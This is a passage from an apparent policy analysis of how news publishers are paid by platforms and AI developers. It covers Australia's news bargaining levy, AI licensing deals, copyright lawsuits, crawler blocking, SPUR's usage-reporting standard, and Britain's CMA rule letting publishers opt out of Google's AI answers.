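The platform in the example owes A$110 million whether or not it carries news. It could escape the charge only by falling below the user or revenue threshold, which would mean giving up most of its Australian business. Payments can therefore go well above what news is worth to the platform. In Sandrini and Somogyi's model, payments that high would lead a platform to withdraw under a bargaining code.

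The levy protects publishers' income but not their traffic. A platform pays the same whether or not it shows news, so the levy gives it no financial reason to keep news. Deals do not require the platform to show news either, because spending that supports the production of journalism also counts. Meta could remove every news link from Facebook in Australia and still cancel its levy by paying eight publishers.

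Platforms are left to choose between paying publishers and paying the government. In an interview published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Mulino said that platforms that refuse deals will have to pay 50% more. Assuming a rate of 2.5%, he roughly estimated that the media would receive A$200–250 million a year if all the platforms made deals and A$350–400 million if none did. The final rate is a tenth higher, which raises these ranges to A$220–275 million and A$385–440 million.

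For the platform in the example, refusing to deal costs an extra A$36.7 million before tax, or a little under 1% of its advertising revenue. A company that fears similar demands elsewhere might accept that cost. Purcell said no platform would trade "a global precedent for a discount here".

Publishers as a group would get more if the platform paid the levy (A$110 million) than if it dealt only with large groups (A$73.3 million). But a publisher that holds out gets nothing from that platform if others sign enough deals to cancel the levy. A company that employs a fifth of the country's eligible editorial staff would receive about A$19.8 million if the platform paid the levy in full, more than the A$18.3 million above which a deal earns the platform no further reduction in the levy. The company would probably still sign a deal, because it can't stop its rivals from signing. The platform can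 choose its partners, so it keeps much of the bargaining power it had before.

### Where the levy money goes

The government distributes the money it collects. According to Julie Eisenberg, a media policy researcher at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), half of the first 10% goes to Australian Associated Press, the national newswire. The other half funds grants for outlets with revenue below A$150,000, the smallest of which the 2021 code left out. From a levy of A$110 million, each half would be A$5.5 million.

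Registered news businesses share the remaining 90% according to how many full-time-equivalent editorial workers they employ. The count covers people who find, check, report or edit news of public significance. It leaves out presenters and opinion writers but includes freelancers, whom the Canadian regulator excluded. Staff at small, regional or remote outlets, and at outlets that serve diverse communities, count for 1.2 each, so a regional paper with ten journalists would be paid as if it had twelve.

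Recipients must also show that they plan to keep their editorial staff, maintain staff numbers during the following year and report on them. In Canada, by contrast, Google's payment stays the same even if the whole industry cuts jobs. Australia's conditions apply only to money from the fund, not to private deals between publishers and platforms. The government hopes not to make payments from the fund, though they are the ones most closely tied to journalists' jobs.

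Eisenberg objects that the law does not prevent what critics call double-dipping, in which a publisher with platform deals also takes a full share of the fund. If Google signed deals and Meta paid the levy, for example, Google's partners could collect from both. She also thinks every likely outcome favours the larger companies. Her research centre had argued for a simple tax on platforms, distributed fairly to all media, so that the platforms would not choose the winners. She suspects that American trade objections helped to rule that out.

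Small publishers made a similar complaint before the bill passed. Lawrence Gibbons of the Public Interest Publishers Alliance told PIJI that platforms could "very easily" meet their obligations by making a few deals with major companies. His group wanted the law to reserve 25% of all money from deals and the levy for small and medium publishers. Independents and Greens in Parliament proposed a larger grants fund, open to publishers with revenue of up to A$20 million, but their amendments failed.

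Larger publishers were happier. Michael Miller, who runs News Corp in Australia, had said the August changes would "gut the incentive" to strike fair deals, but he praised the final law. Country Press Australia, which represents about 240 local mastheads, said the best outcome would be commercial agreements rather than collecting a charge, according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). Free TV Australia, the commercial broadcasters' association, said its members had spent A$408 million on news in the 2024 financial year. A$220–275 million a year for the whole industry is substantial by comparison.

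### The trade dispute

Meta said in June that the draft levy breached the free trade agreement between Australia and the United States and could bring an American response (Constantin, 2026, *Meta accuses Australia of breaching trade pact over news bargaining tax*). According to CCIA, the agreement forbids either country from making an advantage, such as a lower tax, conditional on domestic content, yet a platform can reduce the levy only by spending money with Australian news businesses. CCIA also argues that the levy treats American companies worse than similar Australian ones.

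The domestic content argument is stronger than the discrimination argument, because the offset depends on buying from Australians. A trade panel would still have to decide whether the clause covers payments for journalism. The discrimination argument relies on the levy's effect, since the thresholds apply to companies of any nationality. None of the four companies that ministers expect to pay is Australian, and three are American.

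CCIA also objects that the levy has no real connection to any benefit a platform gets from news, since it applies even to platforms that carry none. This is true, and it is why the levy works. If the charge rose with the amount of news on a platform, platforms would again have an incentive to remove news. But Mulino defended the law as compensation from platforms that share news, and that justification would not fit Facebook if Meta removed news and still had to pay.

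The White House called the draft "foreign extortion". After the law passed, some Republicans called for retaliation against a "loser country", according to *Why some US Republicans want to punish Australia over new charges* (Gao, 2026). American pressure may matter more than the legal case. Canada gave up its digital services tax in 2025, and its news law became part of wider trade talks in 2026.

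### Why the levy leaves out AI services

Mulino said the government had "consciously separated" AI from the levy. According to PIJI, he said the levy was a response to platforms that share news in its existing form, while a separate process was looking at how AI might use news to produce something new. He pointed to a July speech in which the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that Australian creatives, including journalists, would keep ownership of their work. Nearly one in ten Australians now get news from tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity, according to a University of Canberra report that PIJI cites.

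The exclusion is part of the definition of a search service. According to JWS, a service does not qualify if it solely or primarily uses large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. A search engine that uses such a model only to summarise or interpret its results still qualifies, so advertising on Google pages with AI Overviews counts towards the levy. KPMG describes the excluded services more narrowly, as stand-alone ones that answer without searching the internet. The two summaries differ on whether the exclusion would cover a chatbot that searches the web before answering.

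The levy excludes services that primarily use a language model, a line that will become harder to draw as search engines rely more on AI. If Google replaced most of its links with conversational answers, it could argue that its search engine qualified for the exclusion. If that argument succeeded, the levy would shrink just as publishers lost more visits. Some AI companies would owe little even without the exclusion, because the levy counts only advertising revenue, not subscriptions.

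AI deals can still reduce a platform's levy. Spending counts towards the offset if it pays for making a publisher's news available online through any company in the platform's group. AdNews' *Nine closes AI content deal with Microsoft* (2026) reports that Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to pay Nine for the use of its news in the Copilot assistant. If LinkedIn owes the levy, Microsoft may be able to set payments like these against it. Google and Meta could do the same with deals for their own AI products. A developer without a large platform, such as OpenAI, owes no levy, so the offset gives it no incentive to pay Australian publishers.

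### The first months

Google and Meta use calendar years, so their first levy covers 2025, which had ended before Parliament voted. Transitional rules let a wider range of past deals count, including some with unregistered publishers and, up to a limit, payments for advertising. Meta stopped signing news deals in 2024, so it will probably owe most or all of the first charge. Companies must file a return within six months of the end of the financial year on 30 June, so the first returns are due by the end of December 2026.

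The end of December also matters for the second year, because platforms can use only deals they complete within their own reporting period. Neither Google nor Meta appears to have announced a new deal under the law by early December. Google had earlier ended its agreements with 24 small publishers, according to AdNews' *Google changes deal with small Australian publishers*.

Eastmoney's *谷歌取消与澳大利亚广播公司每年1500万澳元的协议* (2026), a one-line Chinese wire item, reported on 25 November that Google had cancelled its A$15 million-a-year agreement with the ABC. It gave no reason. If the ABC counts as a large news group, the payment would have reduced Google's levy by A$22.5 million. Google may have enough other deals to do without this one, may want to renegotiate, or may have decided to pay the levy.

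## Licensing deals between AI developers and publishers

No bargaining code has yet made an AI developer negotiate with a newspaper, and Australia's levy excludes services built mainly on language models. Developers have nevertheless licensed news since 2023, when OpenAI made a deal for the archive of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), a running tally by the newsletter Media and the Machine, listed 48 news deals and 16 music and audio deals by June 2026. Most of the contracts are secret, so the sums below come mainly from press reports.

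### What the contracts cover

Five of the better-documented deals show how much the terms vary. The details come from Tobitt's list, OpenAI's announcement *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024), and Davies's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (2026).

| Deal | Reported sum | Length | Uses covered | Basis of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and News Corp, May 2024 | Over US$250m in total | Five years | Showing current and archived articles in answers; improving products | Not public |
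| Amazon and The New York Times, May 2025 | US$20–25m a year | Not public | Showing summaries and short excerpts, for example through Alexa; training | Annual sum |
| Meta and People Inc, December 2025 | Not public | Several years | Use in Meta's AI products | Flat fee |
| Meta and News Corp, March 2026 | Up to US$50m a year | At least three years | Use of the archive and retrieval of new articles, from American and British titles | Annual sum with a ceiling |
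| Amazon and Reach, March 2026 | Not public | Not public | Amazon's Nova model; Alexa's answers | By use |

News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, The Times of London and much of the Australian press, could receive a combined US$100 million or so a year from OpenAI and Meta, roughly 1% of its revenue. Under the threat of the 2021 code, Google pays News Corp an estimated A$70 million a year in Australia alone, close to what OpenAI pays for the company's main titles worldwide.

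Few publishers can expect anything similar. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations between US$1 million and US$5 million a year, and the British magazine group Future described its own OpenAI deal as "not financially material".

A flat fee gives both sides certainty because it doesn't change with use. Jon Roberts, chief innovation officer of the American magazine publisher People Inc, called its Meta contract a "multi-year, all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express in Britain, wanted payment by use, and its chief executive praised the Amazon deal for providing it. Microsoft also pays by use, through a marketplace that People Inc joined in November 2025. Payment by use lets a publisher earn more as AI products grow, but its income falls if use falls, and it depends on a count that only the developer can make.

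Training is becoming a smaller part of licensing deals between AI developers and publishers. Media and the Machine counted two deals giving developers live access to articles in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, with 34 projected for 2026. Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 AI licensing deals across all kinds of content by September, also sees training becoming less common in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Le Monde's contract with the AI search company Perplexity excludes training. One likely reason for the shift is that developers believe they can train on public web pages for free, but recent news is useful to them only if they can get it promptly.

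Meta's recent deals follow this pattern. In December 2025 it signed seven, with publishers including CNN, Fox News and USA Today, to bring current news into its AI assistant. It has since launched an assistant called Muse and, according to Davies, signed the magazine publisher Condé Nast in 2026. David Buttle, a consultant to publishers, told Davies that product and lifestyle journalism could support the shopping features of Meta's AI. If he is right, a newspaper that mostly covers councils and courts has less to offer Meta than a magazine that reviews products.

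### Google's pilot

Google announced its first group of AI deals with publishers in December 2025, as additions to its existing commercial partnerships. The participants included Der Spiegel, El País, The Guardian and The Times of India. Google tests AI-written overviews and audio briefings on their Google News pages, and news agencies such as AP and South Korea's Yonhap supply current information to the Gemini chatbot. Tobitt notes that these are not licensing deals, although publishers are believed to receive cash.

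Google plans to end the programme that pays publishers an annual fee for featuring their articles in Google News, according to PYMNTS, so publishers that refuse to grant the broad rights Google reportedly wants would eventually lose that fee. PYMNTS was summarising a June 2026 report by The Information, a technology news site, which relied on one unnamed source. Google's spokesperson replied that the company was expanding its partnerships as people's news preferences changed, which doesn't settle whether Google is asking for those rights.

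If the report is accurate, Google is using its existing payments to publishers as leverage to obtain AI rights. Many publishers have built these payments into their budgets, and Google offered similar ones in Australia to avoid designation under the code. A publisher that refuses the new terms would lose some of its current income. French publishers have some protection that most publishers elsewhere lack, because Google's 2022 commitments require it to negotiate over Showcase separately from payment for the content it displays.

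In the same month, Google published a policy paper that called for new "value exchange models" with publishers. Brooker (2026) reports in *Google accepts need for 'new value exchange' with publishers* that Google argues training on publicly available web data should stay legal, and that developers should let site owners refuse it with a machine-readable tag. Google is exploring payment for grounding, but only for websites whose content "meaningfully contributes to the freshness and factuality" of AI answers. This concedes less than "value exchange" suggests, because Google would decide which websites contribute enough, and a publisher that disagreed could not take the matter to an arbitrator.

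### Copyright suits as leverage

Publishers not covered by a bargaining code can still sue. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for copying millions of articles, and the court has since combined its case with those of several other publishers, including the Daily News, The Intercept and Ziff Davis. The companies argue that the copying was fair use, an American doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Courts weigh four factors, and this dispute centres on two: whether the use transforms the original into something different, and whether it harms the market for the original.

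OpenAI and Microsoft have asked the judge to decide the question without a trial. As of 2 November 2026, the judge had not ruled (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. American law normally sets damages of at least US$750 for each registered work that a defendant infringes, so if all of them qualified, the minimum would be US$8.1 billion. The judge has narrowed some of the claims, but the risk of paying even a fraction of that sum gives OpenAI a reason to consider buying licences.

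AI developers and publishers can both cite the earliest American rulings on generative AI. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training would often be unlawful because a model can flood the market with competing works, a theory lawyers call market dilution. The theory suits news publishers, whose readers can ask a chatbot what happened instead of opening the paper. Several briefs filed in support of OpenAI argue against it.

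The federal government has also taken OpenAI's side, though the judge doesn't have to agree. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports the government's argument that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability.

Publishers may do better on the separate question of grounding. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither party, told the court that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers likely was not. The publishers argue that neither is fair use, and that putting an article online gave OpenAI no implied permission to copy it (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). If the judge adopted Wikimedia's distinction, publishers would lose much of their leverage over past training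 but keep some over live access, the part of the market that is growing.

Even then, paraphrasing could often protect a developer, as it would in Europe under Advocate General Szpunar's opinion. A Perplexity spokesperson responded "You can't copyright facts" when CNN sued the company in May 2026 after licensing talks failed.

Lawsuits are also slow. The Times's case has not reached trial after almost three years, and Roger Lynch, then chief executive of Condé Nast, warned in 2024 that many media companies could go out of business before the courts decided. A claim can fail too because of where the copying took place. The picture agency Getty withdrew the training part of its British case against Stability AI during the trial, and OpenAI has argued that Indian judges can't hear a claim over servers in other countries. But a German music rights society won its case against OpenAI, and Press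 Gazette reports that some saw the ruling as a precedent for journalists.

### What a settlement buys

Most publishers that sue would probably accept a licence instead of a judgment, as Folha did with OpenAI. But a settlement binds only the parties and sets no precedent for a newspaper that can't afford to sue. If the Times settled before the judge ruled, it might get good terms but leave the fair use question open for everyone else.

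The largest AI copyright settlement so far is of limited use to news publishers. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay book authors and publishers about US$1.5 billion, or roughly US$3,000 a work. Judge Alsup had objected to the pirated copies, not to the training, and most news articles are on the open web. The case may be more relevant to publishers with paywalls. The Times alleges in its separate suit against Perplexity that the company takes articles from behind the newspaper's paywall.

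Anthropic paid for news for the first time in November 2026, in a deal with AP that covered polling data on the night of the midterm elections. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, reports that as recently as August media executives had said Anthropic considered its use of publishers' content fair use and had no plans to license it. No news publisher had sued the company. It seems to have paid because it needed reliable figures within minutes. Poll results are facts, which copyright barely protects, so AP was selling speed and accuracy more than permission. This puts a news agency with a live feed in a strong position, but most newspapers have no such feed.

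### Blocking and charging crawlers

Publishers can also refuse access, usually through robots.txt, a file on a website that lists which crawlers may copy which pages. Compliance is voluntary, and one industry executive told Press Gazette that AI companies had ignored the file and copied from his site more than 12 million times in three months. Services such as Cloudflare and TollBit can block crawlers or charge for access.

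They can only do so if they recognise the crawler. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that some crawlers pose as human readers and others falsely identify themselves as another company's, such as Google's. The network company Fastly found that bots made up 49% of web traffic and that 99% of that bot traffic was unwanted or impossible to verify. Fastly sells protection against bots, and the 99% figure combines harmful bots with unidentified ones, but the problem is clearly large.

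AI developers can get articles without crawling publishers' sites themselves. Alex Springer, a technical lead for a coalition of publishers, points out that companies can get articles quickly with free credits from scraping services such as Exa and Parallel, while negotiating permission takes much longer (Abu-Fadel, 2026, in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*). Publishers that charge per crawl earn nothing from developers that get articles this way.

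Google identifies itself when it crawls sites, so it poses a different problem. Penske Media, which owns Variety and Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025, complaining that it could not keep its articles out of AI Overviews without harming its place in ordinary search results. According to the suit, an overview appears in about a fifth of the Google results that link to a Penske site. Blocking Google hurts such a publisher far more than it hurts Google, and may also leave AI answers relying on weaker sources.

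Publishers have therefore asked for laws that would make crawlers identify themselves. New York's legislature passed a Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which in June 2026 was awaiting the governor's signature. It would let news sites demand the identity of a suspected violator and claim damages. About 300 publishers asked Congress in September to ban disguised AI bots. In Britain, a bill from the Conservative MP Damian Hinds would require every bot to declare its operator and purpose. The heads of eight national newspapers, including The Guardian and The Sun, asked the prime minister in October to support the bill (Tobitt, 2026, in *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots*), which is unlikely to pass without the government's backing. These measures would affect prices by making publishers' refusals more credible, but none would require developers to buy content.

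### SPUR and the missing data

Even a publisher with a contract usually doesn't know how much an AI company uses its work. Buttle, who was heavily involved in the Financial Times's early deal with OpenAI, told the newsletter News Machines that such agreements were not built around usage data. The publisher therefore has to name a price without knowing which articles the developer's systems fetch and how often, which the developer can see.

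Buttle later co-founded the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR), which the BBC, the Financial Times, The Guardian, The Telegraph and Sky News launched in February 2026. By October it had more than 80 members in over 20 countries (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). SPUR develops common rules and technical tools, but its members still negotiate their own deals.

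The SPUR Coalition launched its Content Telemetry Standard on 2 October, a format in which AI companies would report to publishers on their use of articles (Granger, 2026, in *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). Press Gazette's *SPUR publishes common language for tracking AI use of publisher content* lists the five stages that the format separates: retrieval of a page, grounding (loading its text into the model's context), citation in an answer, display to a user, and engagement, such as a click. Under SPUR's proposed terms, companies would report each event as it happens to a destination that the publisher chooses.

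The stages matter because each could have a different price. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a train crash. It retrieves twelve articles, loads five into the model and cites two, and the user clicks on one. At present, the twelve publishers can see only that their articles were retrieved. Paying per retrieval would reward all twelve, including seven whose work contributed nothing, while paying per citation would leave out three whose reporting may have shaped the answer.

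Google's French commitments require it to give publishers comparable data on request, but SPUR cannot force AI developers to do the same. SPUR has invited technology companies to join an advisory board, but a developer that profits from knowing more than the seller has little reason to share what it knows unless publishers make reporting a condition of sale. Large members could do that when they renew their contracts. Seven trade groups from Europe and Canada also asked governments in October for rules that would let publishers see how AI companies use their work (Rijo, 2026, in *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*).

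### Selling together

Other groups want to sell licences jointly. The RSL Collective, launched in September 2025, plans to offer AI companies everything its roughly 1,500 members publish for a single price. The licence was not yet active when the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, described the plan in 2026. The company ProRata already pays publishers half the advertising revenue from its AI search tool, in proportion to how much of each answer comes from their work. But ProRata is a small buyer, and its terms are weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would accept.

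Denmark offers the clearest test of joint bargaining without a bargaining code. DPCMO, a collective representing almost the whole Danish news industry, has interim agreements with Google, Microsoft's Bing and three other search engines over the extracts they display. It has no agreement with OpenAI, and no Danish news organisation had signed one individually. DPCMO says OpenAI declined meaningful negotiations and then refused to take part in talks with a mediator appointed by the Danish government. DPCMO sued OpenAI in February 2026.

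The two outcomes probably differ because of the law. The press publishers' right clearly covers extracts in search results, so search engines needed permission. Whether that right or ordinary copyright requires a licence for what OpenAI did remains disputed, and publishers couldn't make up for the lack of a clear obligation by negotiating together. Denmark is also a small country, so OpenAI loses little by paying no Danish publishers, provided its models already write good Danish.

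### Who has a deal

Tobitt's list had 41 entries in late May 2026, many of them covering several publishers. Seventeen entries were deals with OpenAI. One of these was with the picture library Shutterstock, and the other 16 covered 17 publishers. Ten of the publishers were American, three were British, and France, Germany, Norway and Spain had one each. Thirteen of the 17 published mainly in English, and none was based in Africa, Asia or Latin America.

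The gaps have narrowed a little since then. Folha's settlement added Brazil in June, and Everything-PR's *AI licensing tracker* (2026) lists OpenAI deals in India from September, at a reported US$3–5 million. Madhav Chinnappa, who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. The May list fits that description exactly outside the United States and Britain. Google's pilot is broader, with named partners in nine countries, including Argentina, Indonesia and South Korea, though its partners are also mostly leading national titles or news agencies.

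A publisher's size affects its chances of a deal as much as its language does. No independent local newspaper was among OpenAI's 17 publishers. Other deals do cover local titles, usually because they belong to a chain such as Gannett, which brought more than 200 of them into a deal with Perplexity. Many smaller outlets have only a revenue-sharing agreement with Perplexity or ProRata, with no published minimum payment. In Canada, by contrast, Google's money reached 445 businesses, some of them tiny, because the law required an agreement open to every eligible outlet.

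Facebook's deals with publishers before the codes are the closer precedent. The company opened a news section in the United States in 2019, chose which publishers to pay, and reportedly gave The New York Times just over US$20 million a year, about what Amazon pays the newspaper now. In 2022 Facebook told publishers that it would not renew the deals. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* quotes writers at The Atlantic and Vox who criticised their employers' OpenAI deals in 2024 by recalling the platforms' earlier promises.

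The parallel with Facebook's news deals is incomplete. Facebook was almost the only buyer for its kind of news section, whereas People Inc has sold to OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, so losing one contract would hurt it less. Developers also face lawsuits that Facebook never did. OpenAI faces around 20 active lawsuits and has around 20 publisher deals (Tobitt, 2026, in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). But like Facebook, developers choose whom to pay, and their contracts expire. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI ends in 2029, and its contract with Meta could end the same year.

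## Britain's rule on Google's use of news in AI search

Most publishers have no licensing deal with an AI developer, and until 2026 they could keep their articles out of Google's AI answers only by harming their place in its ordinary search results. On 3 June 2026 Britain became the first country to require Google to let publishers withdraw from AI answers and stay in search. The rule, imposed by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the country's competition regulator, does not make Google pay publishers.

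### One crawler for two uses

Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, to collect pages for its search results and its AI products. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a consultation paper from January, described three ways publishers could restrict Google's use of their pages. The "noindex" tag removed a page from Google. The "nosnippet" tag kept a page's text out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, but also removed the description under its ordinary link. Google-Extended did not apply to AI features in search.

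In 2019, while arguing for changes to the EU copyright directive, Google published research in which showing less detail about publishers' pages cut their traffic by 45%. The CMA collected data from 13 news and press publishers and found that Google supplied 37% of their online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. Google handles more than 90% of general searches in Britain, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026).

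Publishers therefore had to choose between disappearing from the main search engine and letting the crawler use their work in answers that reduced their visits. An internal Google experiment confirmed that people click through to publishers less often when an AI Overview appears, though the CMA withheld the figure as confidential.

### Strategic market status

Under a 2024 law, the CMA can give a company strategic market status in a digital activity linked to Britain, such as search. The company must have large and firmly established market power in that activity and a strategically important position. The CMA designated Google for general search on 10 October 2025, which does not imply that Google has done anything wrong. Designation allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are rules written for that company alone. Each rule must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and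 transparency, and its burden must be proportionate.

Designation in Britain leads first to rules about a company's conduct, whereas designation under Australia's 2021 code leads to bargaining over payment. British law allows final-offer arbitration only as a last resort, against a company that has broken an order about payment terms.

The CMA treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of search, but not the Gemini assistant. The publisher rule still applies to Gemini because it covers whatever Google does with pages it collected for search.

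### What Google must do

The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), goes further than the January paper of the same title. It requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from grounding and training, both inside and outside search. For grounding in search, publishers must be able to choose by page or directory, so a newspaper could withhold its investigations but not its recipes.

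The January proposal had left out fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model for a particular task. Publishers warned that Google could make up for losing articles for grounding by fine-tuning its search models on them, and the CMA added it. The control applies only to future training, so Google need not remove anything a model has already learned.

Google may not rank or display a publisher's ordinary links differently because the publisher opted out, or retaliate against the publisher in other countries. It also may not get the withdrawn pages from someone else, for example by paying another company to crawl them. It may still use open-source datasets, although publishers objected that the legality of some is disputed.

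Google must also tell publishers how often their pages appear in AI features and how often people click on them. It must label the resulting visits so that publishers can check in their own records whether those readers stay or subscribe. Previously, Google did not tell publishers how often their pages appeared in AI Overviews, and its terms of service barred them from scraping its results to find out. Google may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, though more than a dozen respondents asked for separate ones.

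The attribution duty is looser. Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately and give users a clear way to reach them, but it may also consider "design aesthetics". The CMA dropped a plan to make Google publish figures on the factual accuracy of its answers, because its competitors would not have to publish theirs.

The rule protects publishers anywhere in the world, but only in answers that Google shows to users in Britain. Most of the duties took effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer page-level control.

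On 17 June the CMA added a rule requiring Google to rank unpaid search results fairly and objectively (Saran, 2026, *CMA puts in place fair ranking measures on Google Search*). This should reinforce the ban on retaliation, since a publisher that slips down the results after opting out will rarely be able to prove why. But the rule does not stop Google from placing an AI answer above the links. Stronger rivals to Google would give publishers another route to readers, but KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, expected the CMA's proposals to change market shares marginally at most.

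### Google's objections

Google argued that page-level control would require it to crawl sites constantly and would confuse users, but later told the CMA that the control was feasible within nine months. It also warned that a control over fine-tuning could make its search engine worse at judging the relevance of excluded pages, then said it did not expect to need an additional control. These concessions weaken its objections.

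Google's complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. The rule restricts Google but leaves OpenAI and Perplexity subject only to general copyright law. The CMA replied that it was addressing problems that arise from Google's position in search. Google also opposed separate controls for training and grounding outside search, arguing that publishers would accept grounding for the traffic and refuse the training that makes the products possible. The CMA did not require these controls.

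The largest dispute was over whether Google should run separate crawlers for search and AI. The BBC, the Guardian Media Group and Cloudflare preferred separate crawlers because publishers could then block the AI crawler themselves instead of trusting Google to honour a setting. One trade association pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already use separate crawlers, but Microsoft told the CMA that requiring them would be disproportionate.

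The CMA judged the two remedies about equally effective and chose the cheaper one, which did not require Google to run separate crawlers. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, so duplicating it would be costly for Google and for the sites it visits. The CMA relied partly on Google's own cost estimates, which publishers disputed. Separate crawlers would still have required some trust in Google, because it could pass pages between its systems after collecting them.

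### Control before payment

Some respondents wanted the CMA to move straight to payment. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, asked it to speed up work on fair terms. Which? (2026), a consumer group, supported the proposals as first steps and wanted more to follow soon. In a joint response, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen argued for compulsory licensing and said the EU's press publishers' right had done little to offset Google's bargaining power.

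The CMA had written in January that control was "an important precondition" for reasonable terms. As long as Google could use articles in its AI answers without paying, publishers could withhold them only by leaving search. The CMA therefore wanted to give publishers something to bargain with before deciding whether to regulate the terms. This also meant it did not have to work out what news is worth to an AI answer. If the opt-out does not lead to fair payment, the CMA has promised to bring forward work on "a fair exchange of value", but it has set no date or test for doing so.

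The European experience that Davies and Cohen cited is a warning about rights of refusal. But under the British rule, a publisher that refuses AI use keeps its extracts and photographs in search, which French publishers would have lost by refusing Google's terms in 2019.

### Whether an opt-out creates bargaining power

The CMA reasons that Google will offer better terms to publishers that can leave, but whether it does depends on how easily Google can replace them.

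Suppose, using invented figures, that ten newspapers cover the same story and each would get 100 visits from Google without an AI answer. With an AI answer, each gets 60 visits, 55 from ordinary links and five from links inside the answer. A newspaper that opts out alone keeps the 55 and loses the five, because Google can write the answer from the other nine. Google loses almost nothing when one newspaper opts out, so it has little reason to pay that newspaper to opt back in.

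If Google could no longer write a useful answer once eight of the ten newspapers had left, the answer would disappear and all ten would get 100 visits again. None of the eight would want to return, because the answer would come back and the returning newspaper's visits would fall to 60. But the first seven to leave would lose visits until an eighth left, so each newspaper would rather the others went first.

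Google could also break up such a boycott cheaply by winning back just one of the eight newspapers, which would accept any payment worth more than the 40 visits it would lose. The other seven would then be worse off than if they had never left. Only one newspaper would have earned money from the opt-out, much as OpenAI has tended to sign one publisher per country.

Publishers could avoid this by bargaining together, as the Australian code allowed. None of the five duties listed in the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) provides for collective bargaining.

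A publisher is harder to replace when no other outlet has its story. If only one local paper covers a planning dispute and that paper withdraws, Google might be unable to answer questions about the dispute, but few people search for planning disputes, so the answers are worth little to Google. A national investigation attracts far more searches, but rival newspapers soon repeat its findings and Google can use their versions.

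Some features of the rule make it easier for publishers to opt out together. The CMA extended it to publishers outside Britain partly so that those who opt out would not lose readers to rivals that could not opt out. Foreign publishers can still choose to stay in, however. Page-level control should reduce what a newspaper loses by joining a collective refusal, since it could withdraw only the articles that Google would find hardest to replace. The CMA acknowledged publishers' fears that AI Overviews are too prominent for them to leave, but still expected the rule to improve their bargaining position. Its decision contains no estimate of how many publishers would have to opt out before Google offered to pay.

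### The toggle and its uptake

Google announced its own control on the day of the CMA's order. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* describes the control, a switch in Search Console, where site owners monitor their search listings. A site that opts out receives no traffic from AI features, and Google says the choice does not affect ranking. Google first tested the switch with some British sites. It has since begun offering it in other countries, according to *Search Generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK* by the marketing agency Herdl.

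The first version of Google's opt-out switch fell short of the CMA's rule. It did not let publishers choose page by page, according to PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. Google's new data on AI features covered impressions but not clicks, an industry source complained in Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*. Neither shortfall breached the rule at the time, because the duties had not yet taken effect. Search Engine Journal noted that Google had not said whether it meant the switch to satisfy the rule.

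Publishers that opt out may also lose more than links inside AI answers. Google sometimes shows its Top Stories news box within an AI Overview, and an analyst at the search-tracking company NewzDash said the switch would probably remove a publisher from that box, according to Search Engine Journal. Google has not confirmed this. If the analyst is right, publishers may have no remedy, because the ban on unequal treatment covers only results outside AI features.

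Neither Google nor the CMA appears to have published figures on how many publishers have opted out. Digiday found that many in the industry expected very few to do so. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which sells advertising for independent websites, called the option "nonsensical" and doubted that anyone would use it. These predictions come from people with an interest in stronger rules, but they fit the example above.

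Better evidence should come soon, because Google must report to the CMA every six months during the first year, including data on the use of each control. The CMA expects to require Google to publish a summary. Low uptake alone would be hard to interpret, since a publisher may stay in because it values the links or because leaving on its own would do it too much harm. New payments from Google to British publishers would be more informative, and the CMA plans to track them.

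### The European Commission's inquiry

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an antitrust inquiry into Google's use of publishers' content for AI. The CMA could write a rule without finding that Google had broken the law, whereas the Commission must show that Google abused a dominant position. If it does, it can fine Google up to 10% of its global annual revenue.

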